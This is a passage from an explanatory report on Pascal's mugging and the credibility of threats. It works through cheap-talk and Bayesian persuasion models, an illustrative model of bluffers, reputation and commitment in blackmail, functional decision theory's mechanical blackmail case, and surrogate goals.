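Crawford gives the example of Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, which rated shares from 1 for "buy" to 5 for "sell". Between 1999 and 2001 he gave no internet company a 4 or a 5. He kept his rating of LifeMinders at 2 for the short run and 1 for the long run while its price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, and he disparaged the company in private emails. An investor who knew his habits could have treated a 3 as a warning. But so many good and bad companies shared the top grades that no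 investor could have worked out what Blodget really thought of each one by correcting his ratings.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, remove the top of the scale, which is reasonable for something like a share price. The sender can then always go a little higher, and there is an equilibrium in which every truth has its own claim. They also let some listeners take claims literally. Suppose a share is worth x, an analyst wants the market to value it at x + b, and a fraction α of investors are credulous. He announces x + b/α. The credulous investors believe him, the others subtract b/α, and the average valuation is

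α(x + b/α) + (1 − α)x = x + b

which is exactly what he wanted. The table shows what he says about a share worth $50 if he wants the market to value it at $60.

| Credulous investors | Announced value | Credulous investors overvalue it by | Others believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $70 | $20 | $50 |
| 10% | $150 | $100 | $50 |
| 1% | $1,050 | $1,000 | $50 |

As credulous investors become rarer, the analyst exaggerates more, because he has to mislead each of them further to move the average. He would make the same inflated claims to a single listener who might be credulous, but he would do badly, because the valuation would be either $10 lower than he wants or, at a 10 per cent chance of credulity, $90 higher. Kartik and his co-authors use the case of many investors to defend rules that separate a bank's research from its investment business. Such rules protect the credulous and make no difference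 to investors who already correct for the bias.

A listener can therefore correct for an exaggeration if larger true values produce larger claims and the listener knows how much the sender inflates them. Something must also stop the sender from exaggerating further. Credulous investors restrain the analyst in this way, because a higher claim would lead them to overvalue the share by more than even he wants.

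Nothing similar restrains the mugger. He gets the same five dollars whether his victim fears for a thousand people or for 3^^^^3, so he loses nothing if the victim overestimates the threat. If he is bluffing, there is also no true figure that the victim could work out by subtracting from his claim.

A fraud could be deterred if lying cost him enough. Suppose a show of power that would convince the agent costs a fraud six dollars to stage and costs a real magician nothing. No fraud would stage it to get five dollars, so the agent could believe anyone who did. If such shows became more expensive for frauds as the claimed power grew, the largest claims would be the most credible, which reverses the usual lesson that larger claims are less credible. But this works only if the fraud has to pay for a show, because saying "3^^^^3" is no more expensive than saying "ten".

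When senders can prove what they say, the receiver can also learn from a lack of proof. In one standard model, senders can withhold evidence but can't lie. The sender with the best evidence shows it, so the receiver thinks less of those who stay silent. That gives the sender with the next-best evidence a reason to show it, and so on until everyone has revealed what they know. Kartik extends his model so that senders can be vague or silent without penalty, and shows that it then covers the range between this full disclosure and babbling. A mugger who could easily prove his powers would be in the position of the sender with the best evidence, so offering only words counts against a mugger unless he has some reason to hide what he can do.

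### Listeners who reason a few steps

These equilibria assume that each party correctly anticipates the other's strategy, which people often fail to do when they meet a situation for the first time. Crawford describes an alternative called level-k reasoning, which starts from a listener who believes everything. A level-1 sender expects such a listener and inflates his claim by b, the gap between what he wants and what the listener would want. A level-1 listener expects that and subtracts b. A level-2 sender then adds 2b, and a level-2 listener subtracts 2b. Most people seem to stop after a few steps, and Crawford argues that level-k reasoning fits behavior in laboratory games better than equilibrium does.

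*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) starts with the D-Day landings. Before landing in Normandy, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais. In equilibrium, a message from an enemy with directly opposed interests carries no information, because the enemy would do better not to send anything the receiver could use against it. The Germans should therefore have ignored the fake army, but they overdefended Calais.

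Crawford's model mixes level-k players with sophisticated ones who know how common each kind is. If sophisticated players are common enough, the outcome is the same as if nobody had sent a message. If they are rare, a sophisticated sender sends whatever message deceives the most common kind of listener. He can gain by fooling even a sophisticated listener, because it makes sense for that listener to prepare for the simpler senders he usually meets.

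Disbelief is as exploitable as belief if the sender can predict it. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Cao Cao is fleeing and must choose between an easy road and a difficult one. His pursuer, Kongming, lights campfires along the difficult road and waits there in ambush. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick to keep him off that road, takes it, and runs into the ambush.

An agent that discounts every threat by a fixed factor makes a similar mistake. If it divides each claimed number by 1,000 before applying the threshold rule, bluffers only have to multiply their claims by 1,000. If it then divides by a million, they add three more zeros. Each larger discount leads to larger claims without reducing what the agent pays. The agent needs to account for bluffers making whichever claims it pays for.

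### A model with three claims

The following illustrative model was invented for this report. A share q of senders are capable of doing harm. If the agent refuses to pay, they do harm of 10, 100 or 1,000, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and they always state the true figure. The rest are bluffers, who care only about the money. They do nothing if the agent refuses, and they can name any of the three figures. Paying costs the agent 5 and prevents any harm.

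Suppose q is 1 per cent and 10,000 senders approach the agent. Of the 100 capable ones, 90 threaten 10, nine threaten 100 and one threatens 1,000. An agent that updates naively gives every threat a 1 per cent chance of being real, so it pays when 0.01 × m is more than 5, which means m is above 500. All 9,900 bluffers therefore say 1,000. Only one of the 9,901 threats of 1,000 is real, so the expected stakes after that claim are 1,000/9,901, or about 0.1, but the agent calculates them as 10 and pays 5 each time.

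The agent also refuses every sender who threatens 10 or 100. All of those threats are real, because bluffers don't make claims that the agent won't pay for. In total, the agent pays 49,505 and suffers harm of 1,800. If it had refused everyone, it would have paid nothing and suffered harm of 2,800.

The agent might learn from this and pay only for threats of 10 and 100, which have always been real so far. The bluffers would then switch to those amounts. If they all threatened 100, only nine of the 9,909 threats of that size would be real, and the expected stakes of each would be about 0.09. No rule of paying for some claims and refusing others will last, because bluffers will make the claims the agent pays for, and only capable senders will make the ones it refuses.

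The agent will refuse a claim if enough bluffers make the same claim to bring its expected stakes down to 5. For the single real threat of 1,000, this takes 199 bluffers, because only one claim in 200 is then real and the expected stakes are 1,000/200 = 5.

| Claim | Capable senders | Bluffers needed | Chance that the claim is then true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 1 in 2 |
| 100 | 9 | 171 | 1 in 20 |
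| 1,000 | 1 | 199 | 1 in 200 |
| Total | 100 | 460 | |

There are 9,900 bluffers, and only 460 are needed to make all three claims not worth paying for. In equilibrium, they spread across the claims so that the expected stakes are below 5 for each, and the agent refuses everyone. No bluffer can do better by changing his claim, because the agent wouldn't pay for the others either.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let f(m) be the share of capable senders who threaten m, and let B(m) be the bluffers who claim m, as a share of all senders. The agent refuses m if

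q f(m) × m / (q f(m) + B(m)) ≤ c

which rearranges to

B(m) ≥ q f(m) × (m − c)/c

If m is less than c, the agent refuses even a threat that it knows to be real, so no bluffers are needed. Adding up the bluffers needed for all the larger claims, and comparing the total with the 1 − q available, shows that the agent pays nobody if

q × (mean of m − c, counting only cases where m exceeds c) < c(1 − q)

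This mean covers all capable senders and counts zero for any whose threat is smaller than c. In this model the mean harm is 9 + 9 + 10 = 28, and every threat is above 5, so the mean of m − c is 23. The condition becomes 23q < 5(1 − q), or q < 5/28 (about 18 per cent).

Below that share, there is no equilibrium in which the agent pays anyone. Suppose it sometimes paid for a claim. Bluffers would then make only the claims most likely to be paid. If they avoided a claim above 5, that claim would always be true, so the agent would always pay for it and bluffers would start making it. Bluffers would therefore have to make all three claims. But there are enough of them to bring the expected stakes below 5 for at least one claim. The agent wouldn't pay for that claim, so bluffers would stop making it.

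Now suppose q is 20 per cent. There are 2,000 capable senders and 8,000 bluffers, fewer than the 9,200 bluffers it would take to make paying not worthwhile. The agent pays every sender, and is right to, because the average threat has expected stakes of 0.2 × 28 = 5.6, which is more than the 5 it costs to comply. The bluffers profit without tricking the agent, which knows that four out of five senders are lying but can't tell which.

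The last column of the table bears on the question that Laplace's method left open. When bluffers are just numerous enough, the chance that a claim is true is 5/m, so it falls in proportion as the claimed stakes rise. To get this result, Laplace had to assume evenly distributed tickets and a liar with a fixed preference for the highest one, but in this model it follows because bluffers favor whichever claim is most likely to earn them money. There are more bluffers per capable sender at 1,000 than at 10 because a larger threat remains worth paying for until more bluffers have joined in.

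The assumption that capable senders always tell the truth matters little. If they could choose their claims as freely as bluffers do, the claims would carry no information, and the agent would compare 28q with 5. It would again refuse everyone when q is below 5/28.

The outcome changes slightly if lying takes a little effort. Suppose each bluff takes time and effort worth 0.05 to the bluffer, and he can stay silent instead. If the agent never paid, no bluffer would speak, so every threat would be real and the agent would want to pay. In the new equilibrium, the 460 bluffers in the table speak and the rest stay silent. The agent pays 1 per cent of the time, so each bluffer who speaks can expect 0.05 on average, which just makes up for his effort. The agent makes about six payments for every 10,000 senders, and that number falls towards zero as bluffing takes less effort.

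### How often a threat can be worth paying

A listener who knows the sender's strategy can't be talked into paying very often, whatever that strategy is. This is because, under Bayes' rule, the listener's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average out to what they were before. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) use this fact in *Bayesian Persuasion* to study how much one party can influence another by choosing what evidence to produce, and they note that Bayes' rule puts no other limit on those beliefs.

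Their example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both errors equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least a half. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. Without evidence she would acquit everyone, and with perfect evidence she would convict 30 in 100. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she knows that half of those implicated are guilty, and she convicts all 60.

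On average, at least half of the defendants the judge convicts must be guilty. Only 30 are guilty, so the prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions. He can still mislead the judge when she knows his strategy, but her knowledge limits how often he can succeed.

The same arithmetic applies to threats. The 10,000 senders in the model would do real harm of 2,800 between them if the agent refused them all. For a set of threats to be worth paying for, they must carry at least 5 of that harm each on average. At most 560 threats can do so, or 5.6 per cent. In general, if a fraction r of threats have expected stakes of at least c, they contribute at least r × c to the overall average, which is qE[m], where E[m] is the mean harm among capable senders. Therefore

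r ≤ qE[m]/c

In the model this is 0.01 × 28/5 = 0.056. The formula doesn't include the sizes of the claims, so a sender can't raise the limit by naming a larger number. The limit gives no protection if E[m] is infinite, which can happen if capable senders are rare but can do unbounded harm.

The naive agent judges 99 per cent of threats to be worth paying for. Its estimates of the expected stakes add up to about 99,000, but the senders can do only 2,800 of harm. An agent could use this to check itself. If it judges threats to be worth paying for much more often than the formula allows, it must be wrong about how senders choose their claims, even if it can't yet tell which senders are lying.

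The muggers could reach the limit of 560 only if someone organised them so that the 100 capable senders and 460 of the bluffers spoke and the other 9,440 stayed silent. The prosecutor can arrange something like this because he fixes the rules of the investigation in advance and the judge knows them. Kamenica (2019) argues in a review of this research that full commitment by the sender matches the real institution in most applications. But muggers in separate alleys have no such institution, and each of the 9,440 would rather speak than stay silent. Once they speak, the agent stops paying, so the equilibrium has no payments even though the averaging limit would allow some.

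In this model, the mugger exploits the naive agent's false belief about bluffers, not the expected-utility rule itself. The naive agent and the agent in equilibrium have the same utilities, the same threshold and the same correct belief that 1 per cent of senders are capable. They differ only in how often they expect a bluffer to say "1,000". The naive agent loses because it assumes that bluffers choose their claims in the same proportions as capable senders, when bluffers choose whatever claim it will pay for.

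### What the agent has to know

An agent can also learn the wrong thing from its own records. In the naive agent's records from before it changed its rule, every threat of 100 would have been real, but only because the agent didn't pay in response to such threats. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, 2022) studies this problem in general. People manipulate data that they know will affect a decision, and they do so more when the data has more weight in that decision. The paper shows that the decision-maker should give such data less weight than seems justified, because this makes the data more informative.

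Suppose a lender predicts how reliable each applicant is from a score. Applicants vary as much in their skill at inflating the score as in their reliability, and the two are independent. Each applicant inflates the score by their skill multiplied by the weight the lender gives it. If the lender keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest data, it settles at about 0.68. If the lender instead holds the weight at 0.59, applicants manipulate their scores less, and the average squared error in the predictions falls by about 9 per cent. With less manipulation, however, a weight of 0.74 would fit the new data best. The lender benefits only by committing not to raise the weight, because applicants would respond to any increase by inflating their scores more.

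Applicants' scores remain somewhat informative because manipulating them takes effort, so the lender should still use them. The size of a mugger's claim is much less informative, since he can change it without effort. An agent that learns from experience should therefore consider both how reliable such claims have been and how reliable they would be if it started paying in response to them.

The main objection to this is that real listeners don't know the sender's strategy. Someone stopped by a stranger in an alley hasn't seen 10,000 muggings and can't look up what bluffers usually say. The averaging limit applies only if the listener's model of the sender is correct. If the agent in the three-claim model believed that 20 per cent of senders were capable when only 1 per cent were, it would pay everyone, at a cost of 50,000 for every 10,000 senders. It would reason correctly from its false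 belief, and applying Bayes' rule to a single encounter wouldn't reveal the error.

A sender can also take advantage of a difference in starting beliefs. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* describes a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy and can run an experiment to show him how well it works. In this example, no experiment will make him work harder on average if the two start with the same beliefs, but this no longer follows if their starting beliefs differ. The bureaucrat expects his own beliefs to stay the same on average, whatever the experiment, but a politician who thinks he is too pessimistic expects good evidence to raise them. The averaging limit therefore describes how often the agent should expect a sender to persuade it, and a sender who knows more than the agent may succeed much more often.

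If the agent assumes that bluffers will discover which claims it pays for, it doesn't need statistics about what they say. In the three-claim model, paying for threats of 1,000 prevents an average harm of 0.1 per sender, because one sender in 10,000 would really do that harm. If every bluffer then makes that threat, the policy costs about 4.95 per sender, so the agent can see that it should refuse without knowing what any bluffer has said in the past. The assumption is too cautious if bluffers can't learn the agent's rule. An agent that has never been threatened before may be facing a sender who knows nothing about it, and a threat of 1,000 might then be more credible than it would be in equilibrium.

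Even the cautious agent has to estimate how many senders are capable and how much harm they could do. In the model, these are stipulated numbers with a mean of 28. When a stranger threatens 3^^^^3 people, the agent has only its prior. If that prior is complexity-based, paying would stop being worthwhile only if there were more bluffers than people who have ever lived, so the agent will keep paying however well it understands the mugger.

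## The view that the agent should refuse threats as a policy

In the three-claim model, 10,000 senders threaten the agent whether or not it pays. But people have more reason to threaten an agent that pays than one that is known to refuse. On this view, the agent should choose a policy for a whole class of threats, and count the threats that a policy attracts against it.

### Commitment and critical risk

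Schelling describes several ways a sender can visibly bind himself to a threat he would rather not carry out. He can stake his reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to someone whose salary depends on carrying out the threat. The sender gives up his own power to prevent the harm, which leaves the victim with what Schelling, using a legal term, calls the "last clear chance" to prevent it. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other driver sees this, the other driver has to give way.

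A potential victim can bind itself too. Many universities forbid instructors to change a grade once they have recorded it, so a student has nothing to gain by threatening them. Schelling also suggests a law that would immediately confine a kidnapped person's friends and relatives, leaving the kidnapper nobody to bargain with, though he admits it may be impractical. These defences have to be in place before the sender commits to carrying out the threat, because after that, being stubborn or out of reach only ensures that the harm occurs.

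*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968, first given as a lecture in 1959) describes a game in which the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept that choice or punish it. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so Ellsberg lists four ways to make the threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational (or, like Hitler, be irrational).

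How plausible the threat has to be depends on what Ellsberg calls the victim's critical risk. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defines critical risk as the probability that leaves someone indifferent between two options. His example is a Soviet leadership deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack or wait, when waiting might mean being attacked first. In a case of blackmail, resisting saves the victim c if the threatener doesn't punish it, and costs an extra m − c if he does. Therefore

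critical risk = c / (c + (m − c)) = c/m

Under the threshold rule, a blackmailer succeeds if the victim thinks the probability of punishment is higher than c/m. Each time he multiplies the threatened harm m by ten, the risk the victim will tolerate falls to a tenth.

A blackmailer can try to lower the critical risk or raise the risk the victim perceives. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), Ellsberg uses these terms to explain why American threats worked against the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis but failed against North Vietnam. The Soviet leaders could remove their missiles from Cuba without endangering their regime. North Vietnam's critical risk looked much higher, the risk it perceived was much lower, and the United States could do little to change either.

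The mugger relies entirely on lowering the critical risk. Capable threateners have a reason to keep their threats small, because a threat can fail or go off by accident, as Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain in a study of the missile crisis. The risk of an accident doesn't restrain a bluffer, who has nothing that could go off.

### What one payment can cost

Suppose an agent thinks a threat to kill 50 million people has a one-in-a-million chance of being real, and again counts a life as a dollar. Refusing has an expected loss of $50 and paying costs $5, so the agent should pay if this is the only threat it will ever face. But suppose that n other people will make the same threat if they hear that the agent paid, and that none will if it refuses. Paying everyone costs $5 × (1 + n), while refusing still has an expected loss of $50. The two are equal with nine imitators, and refusing is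 better with ten or more.

| Claimed stakes | Critical risk for a demand of 5 | Expected loss from one refusal | Imitators needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 in a million | 5 | 0 |
| 50 million | 1 in 10 million | 50 | 9 |
| 5 billion | 1 in a billion | 5,000 | 999 |
| 5 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 5 million | 999,999 |

The table assumes that refusing deters every imitator. If instead each imitator is as likely as the first sender to be capable, and a share u of the capable ones would threaten a known refuser anyway, refusing has an expected loss of 50 × (1 + un). When u is a tenth, each new imitator adds 5 to this loss, the same as the cost of paying him, so refusing remains the worse policy however many imitators there are. Refusing can have the lower expected loss only if u is below a tenth. Deterring bluffers only saves the agent the payments it would have made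 under the other policy, because bluffers do a refuser no harm.

### How a few stubborn victims protect the rest

A potential blackmailer may doubt that the agent will really refuse, since the agent does better by paying once he has made the threat. Schelling answers that the agent may have more at stake than the present case. A union that bargains with many employers can say that conceding to one would weaken it with all the others, an argument that is not available to an employer with a single plant. The argument works only if outsiders can see both the original position and the outcome. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also says that an analysis of a single encounter leaves out the effect on onlookers.

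Future threats give the victim little reason to refuse the current one if everybody knows when the threats will end. The last of fifty blackmailers expects to be paid because he knows that the victim has no reputation left to protect. The victim then has no reason to impress him by refusing the forty-ninth, who therefore expects to be paid too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier blackmailer. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that a slight doubt about the victim's character can stop this reasoning from holding. Their example was a monopolist facing a series of possible competitors, but the result carries over to blackmail.

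Suppose each blackmailer in a series gains 5 if the victim pays and loses 5 if it refuses, so he stays away when he thinks refusal is more likely than not. An ordinary victim loses 5 by paying and 8 by refusing, but one victim in a thousand is stubborn and never pays. An ordinary victim would certainly pay the last blackmailer, so that blackmailer stays away only if he thinks the victim is more likely than not to be stubborn.

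The second-to-last blackmailer is easier to deter than the last. Suppose he believes the victim is stubborn with probability b, where b is below a half. The last blackmailer would learn nothing from an earlier refusal if ordinary victims always refused, and would know the victim was stubborn if they never did. In equilibrium, an ordinary victim refuses just often enough that a refusal raises the last blackmailer's belief to a half. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a refusal is then 2b. The second-to-last blackmailer is deterred if this is above a half, so b only has to be above a quarter. The threshold is an eighth for the blackmailer before him, and 1/2^n when n blackmailers remain, counting the current one.

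With ten threats still to come, the belief that a victim is stubborn needs to be only 1 in 1,024 to deter a threat. A belief of one in a thousand therefore deters the first 41 of the fifty threats, although 999 victims in every thousand would rather pay than refuse if nobody were watching. Ordinary victims are willing to imitate stubborn ones because refusing costs only 3 more than paying and may save them a payment of 5 next time.

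In Pascal's mugging, neither the victim nor the mugger has the incentives this argument needs. By the victim's own calculation, refusing loses far more than it could ever save in later payments, so an ordinary victim wouldn't imitate a stubborn one. The mugger also has little to lose. If each attempt takes him effort worth 0.05 and might earn him 5, he stays away only when the chance of a refusal is above 99 per cent. The figure of 1/2^n then becomes 0.99^n, so one stubborn victim in a thousand is enough to deter the next mugger only if at least 688 muggers are still to come, instead of ten.

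### Refusing after the threat arrives

An agent with no reputation to protect and no way to commit in advance might still have reason to refuse threats. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue for this with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would do $1,000,000 of damage to herself and to her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim's response perfectly and runs the program only if the victim would pay. The victim receives a letter demanding the money.

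*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises causal decision theory as "Choose the action with the best causal effect." The program is already running, so paying loses $1,000 and refusing loses $1,000,000. A causal agent therefore pays. The blackmailer chose this victim because she could predict this. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same agent would have paid beforehand for some way to bind itself to refuse.

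Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Two calculators give the same answer to the same sum without exchanging any signal, and an accurate prediction similarly matches the output of the agent's decision function. The agent considers what would happen if that output were different everywhere that anyone computes or predicts it. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer predicts this and sends the letter, and the agent loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", she never sends the letter. The agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

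Refusing can be the better policy even if the blackmailer's predictions are imperfect. Suppose she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay in 0.09 per cent of cases. Among 10,000 refusers, nine receive the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total. Ten thousand payers all receive it and lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Refusing is the better policy as long as the error rate is below 0.1 per cent, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or c/m again. In the paper, the agent pays at an error rate of 0.011 per cent, but the expected loss from refusing would then be only $110, so the intended figure was presumably 0.11 per cent.

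Causal decision theorists would say that those nine refusers each needlessly lost $999,000, because the letter had already arrived and nothing they did could change the blackmailer's prediction. They may have been lucky in the past to be the kind of agent that refuses, but it doesn't follow that refusing was rational. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Allan Gibbard and William Harper, David Lewis, and James Joyce have defended causal decision theory in similar problems by arguing that a predictor can reward irrationality.

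Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would be unfair to punish an agent for using a particular decision theory, but that this blackmailer responds only to what she expects the agent to do, so any agent can avoid her by predictably refusing. They admit that they have no formal definition of a fair problem and no general method for finding which events depend on an agent's decision function. They also concede that refusing after the letter arrives is an odd conclusion.

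Both sides think that an agent should arrange in advance to refuse this blackmailer if it can, so anyone who designs an agent or drafts rules for an institution can accept the policy without settling the dispute. The dispute matters for an agent that has made no such arrangement, because a causal agent would then pay unless it cared about the effect on later blackmailers.

A threat differs from news that merely arrives with a demand. In another of their cases, an honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: her house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. Termites would cost her $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn one had done them, recommends paying, because everyone who gets the letter and pays turns out to have no termites. But paying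 doesn't remove termites, and if 1 per cent of houses have them, a payer loses $990 more on average than a refuser and has termites just as often. Agents that follow causal or functional decision theory refuse to pay.

Functional decision theory offers less protection against an ordinary mugging than the blackmail case suggests. A man who tries the same story on everyone he meets hasn't predicted who will pay, so the agent's policy doesn't affect whether he threatens it. A functional agent then has to compare p × m with c, just as a causal agent does. If p × m is 50 and c is 5, refusing is the better policy only when a mugger is less than a tenth as likely to threaten refusers as payers. If m is 3^^^^3 lives and p stays the same, practically any chance that he would threaten a refuser makes paying the better policy.

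### When the sender commits first

A sender can also make himself unresponsive on purpose. If the blackmailer ran her program on everyone, whatever she predicted, a functional agent would lose $1,000,000 by refusing and $1,000 by paying, so it would pay. A blackmailer who knew this would want to commit to running it on everyone. The agent might in turn resolve to refuse anyone who had made himself unresponsive in order to exploit it. Each side then wants the other to have to treat its commitment as fixed.

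Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. When two people bargain face to face, whoever says them first gets the better deal. But if they bargain by letter, both may bind themselves to incompatible positions before either letter arrives. The advantage goes to whoever can't receive messages, provided the other side knows it. If the sender of a threat has bound himself to carry it out and the victim has bound itself to refuse, both would like to undo the sender's commitment, but they want different things in exchange and may fail to agree in time.

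Suppose an agent that hasn't committed to refusing threats will always end up paying 5, while an agent that has will face a threat only if the sender has already committed to carrying it out, which has probability r. If the threatened harm is m, committing to refuse has an expected loss of r × m, so it is worthwhile only if r is below 5/m. When m is 1,000, that threshold is 0.5 per cent, so a 1 per cent chance that the sender committed first is too high. The risk that both have committed should discourage the sender too, but the sender may have much less to lose. A sender who would be ruined along with the victim has a strong reason to check whether the victim has already committed to refusing.

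### Stakes too large for savings to matter

The imitator example justifies refusal by the money it saves, but there aren't enough possible imitators in the world for those savings to exceed the expected loss from refusing a large enough threat. The justification still fails if we count the risk that a known payer will run out of money. If the agent has $1,000, it can pay only 200 muggers. If a million bluffers come for the money, a mugger who can carry out the threat and arrives at a random point in the queue has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being paid. This makes paying 5,000 times less valuable as protection, but the mugger can make up for that by naming 5,000 times as many victims.

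A better reply leaves out the money, because when the stakes are vast, the agent should care only about which policy makes the harm less likely. Suppose a reputation for paying would lead 100 capable people to threaten the agent, and 2 per cent of their threats would end in disaster even though it was willing to pay, because of an accident, a lost message or an empty bank account. Paying then leads to two disasters, while refusing leads to one if a reputation for refusing would leave only one capable sender undeterred. Refusing is then better however large m is, because m multiplies both sides of the comparison.

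With three undeterred senders, the conclusion would be the opposite, again at any m. So the argument for refusing enormous threats depends on how senders who can carry them out respond to a policy, and nobody has evidence about how beings who can kill 3^^^^3 people behave. With kidnappers, one can at least check how often they target citizens of governments that refuse to pay ransoms. An agent that is only guessing what kind of sender the mugger is resembles Hiller and Hasan's Pascal, who could ignore two sets of remote possibilities only if they balanced almost exactly.

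Schelling points out that a capable sender who can divide his threat into a series of smaller ones can carry out the first few to make the rest believable. An agent that refuses until this happens will lose little to senders who start small, and nothing to bluffers. But if capable senders know it gives in after a demonstration, they have a reason to hurt a few people, so the agent has to decide whether to keep refusing even after one.

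### Warnings that sound like threats

An agent that refuses every message of the form "pay, or something terrible will happen" will also refuse some true warnings. Suppose it receives 100 such messages, each asking for 5 to prevent a harm of 100. Ten come from engineers who have found real faults in dams, and the rest are bluffs. If the agent refuses them all, it loses 1,000, while paying them all costs 500. Refusing doesn't make dam faults less likely, so the agent gains nothing from applying the policy to the engineers.

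*Extortion and trade negotiations* gives three conditions for recognising extortion. The sender does best if the victim gives in, the victim would have been better off if the sender had never made the threat, and carrying out the threat would leave the sender worse off than doing nothing. The engineer doesn't meet these conditions because she isn't going to break the dam, but the mugger does, assuming killing people is of no use to him except to get five dollars.

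The test depends on what would have happened otherwise, and people can disagree about that. Suppose workers say they will strike unless their employer raises wages. This is a threat if they would otherwise have kept working at the old wage, but an offer to sell their labour at a new price if they would otherwise have left. The payoffs alone don't settle which it is. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, with the two sides in effect negotiating a price for not carrying out the threat.

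A sender who knows that the agent acts on warnings will try to turn a threat into a warning. In the mechanical case, once the blackmailer's program is running, she can truthfully say that she no longer controls it and is only telling the victim how to prevent the damage. To treat her as a threatener, the agent has to ask whether she would have started the program if she had expected a refusal. The agent can often avoid paying the speaker by having someone else inspect the dam and paying another firm to repair it, which leaves a mugger with nothing but costs an honest engineer little money.

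### Partial refusal and surrogate goals

An agent can sometimes deter threats without refusing every one. Schelling (1959), in *Randomization of threats and promises*, explains that players in a game of pure conflict randomise to stop their opponents from anticipating their moves. An agent that wants to deter threats would randomise for a different reason. It would want the sender to know the probability of refusal, but not whether it will refuse his particular threat, and it would want that probability to be just high enough to deter him.

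In the mechanical blackmail case, the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if it doesn't. If the victim refuses 0.2 per cent of the time, her expected loss from sending the letter is about $1,000. Suppose she can predict how often the victim refuses but not whether it will refuse on a given occasion, and that she still sends the letter by mistake 0.09 per cent of the time. A victim that always refuses then has an expected loss of $900. A victim that refuses 0.2 per cent of the time loses about $3,000 on average when the letter arrives, so its expected loss is about $2.70.

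This improves greatly on outright refusal, but it works because the blackmailer has so much to lose. The mugger, who has little to lose, will keep trying unless the agent refuses almost every time. The agent must also be able to follow the result of the draw. If it pays whenever the result is to refuse, a sender who finds out will treat it as an agent that always pays.

Another proposal is meant to limit the harm when senders carry out their threats, as some will. The agent adopts a surrogate goal, which means it cares about something otherwise unimportant as much as it cares about the sender's usual target. For example, it might want nobody to smash a certain kind of blue tile, and be willing to pay as much to prevent this as to protect a hostage. A sender can then threaten the tile and expect the same payment as before. If the tile is also easier to attack, he has a reason to threaten it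 instead of the hostage. If the agent doesn't pay and he carries out the threat, he breaks a tile and the hostage is unhurt.

The agent has to actually care about the tile. If it would give up less to save the tile than to save a person, senders will go back to threatening people. If it would give up more, or would spend a lot on guarding tiles when nobody has threatened them, the surrogate goal becomes a new way to exploit the agent. Anyone who deals with the agent also has to be able to tell that it has this goal, since a sender who doesn't know about the tile will threaten the hostage as before.

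A surrogate that is easy to attack creates a further problem. Almost anyone can smash a tile, so if the agent cares about the tile as much as it cares about millions of lives, almost every stranger becomes a capable sender, and q rises from one in a million to nearly 1. To avoid this, the agent could care about the tile only when the person threatening it could have carried out the original threat. But it would then have to judge whether a stranger has that power, which it couldn't do in the original case.

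## When the type of sender limits the stakes

The credibility of a threat has three parts. Capacity is whether the sender can do the harm he describes. Will is whether he would do it if refused and hold back if paid. Reporting is how often someone with both capacity and will would make this claim, compared with someone who lacks at least one of them. Capacity and will determine how likely the threat was to be real before the sender spoke, and reporting determines the likelihood ratio by which the agent should revise that probability.

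The views differ on which of these can limit the stakes. If capable senders always announce their threats, distrust of reporting can't make a threat less probable than it was before the message arrived, so a firmer limit has to come from the sender's abilities and motives.

In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal considers whether the mugger is able and willing to pay before the mugger claims to have magical powers. He doubts that the mugger would honour even a modest promise, mainly because he questions the man's will, and he also doubts that the man has 20,000 livres, which is a question of capacity. The mugger gets around this by claiming a power whose limits Pascal can't observe.

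### Strangers, gangs, states and engineers

What a stranger in the street can carry roughly limits the harm he can do. He might kill a few people with a knife, or perhaps a few dozen with a bomb. An agent that knows nothing else about him can still be fairly sure that he couldn't kill a million. Most of the remaining probability that he could comes from the chance that he isn't an ordinary stranger. He might have stolen a virus from a laboratory or, far less probably, be running the simulation the agent lives in.

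A comment under Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* compares a weak threat that the victim can see with a strong one known only by hearsay. Two muggers each demand $10. One has a homemade pistol that fires a single shot, so a victim who refuses has a good chance of escaping with a minor wound or none. The other is unarmed but claims that his friend, a professional sniper, is watching. If she exists, refusing him means almost certain death. The man with the pistol has never met her, but the rumour stops him from shooting the unarmed man. His fear isn't further evidence that she exists, since he has only heard the same story.

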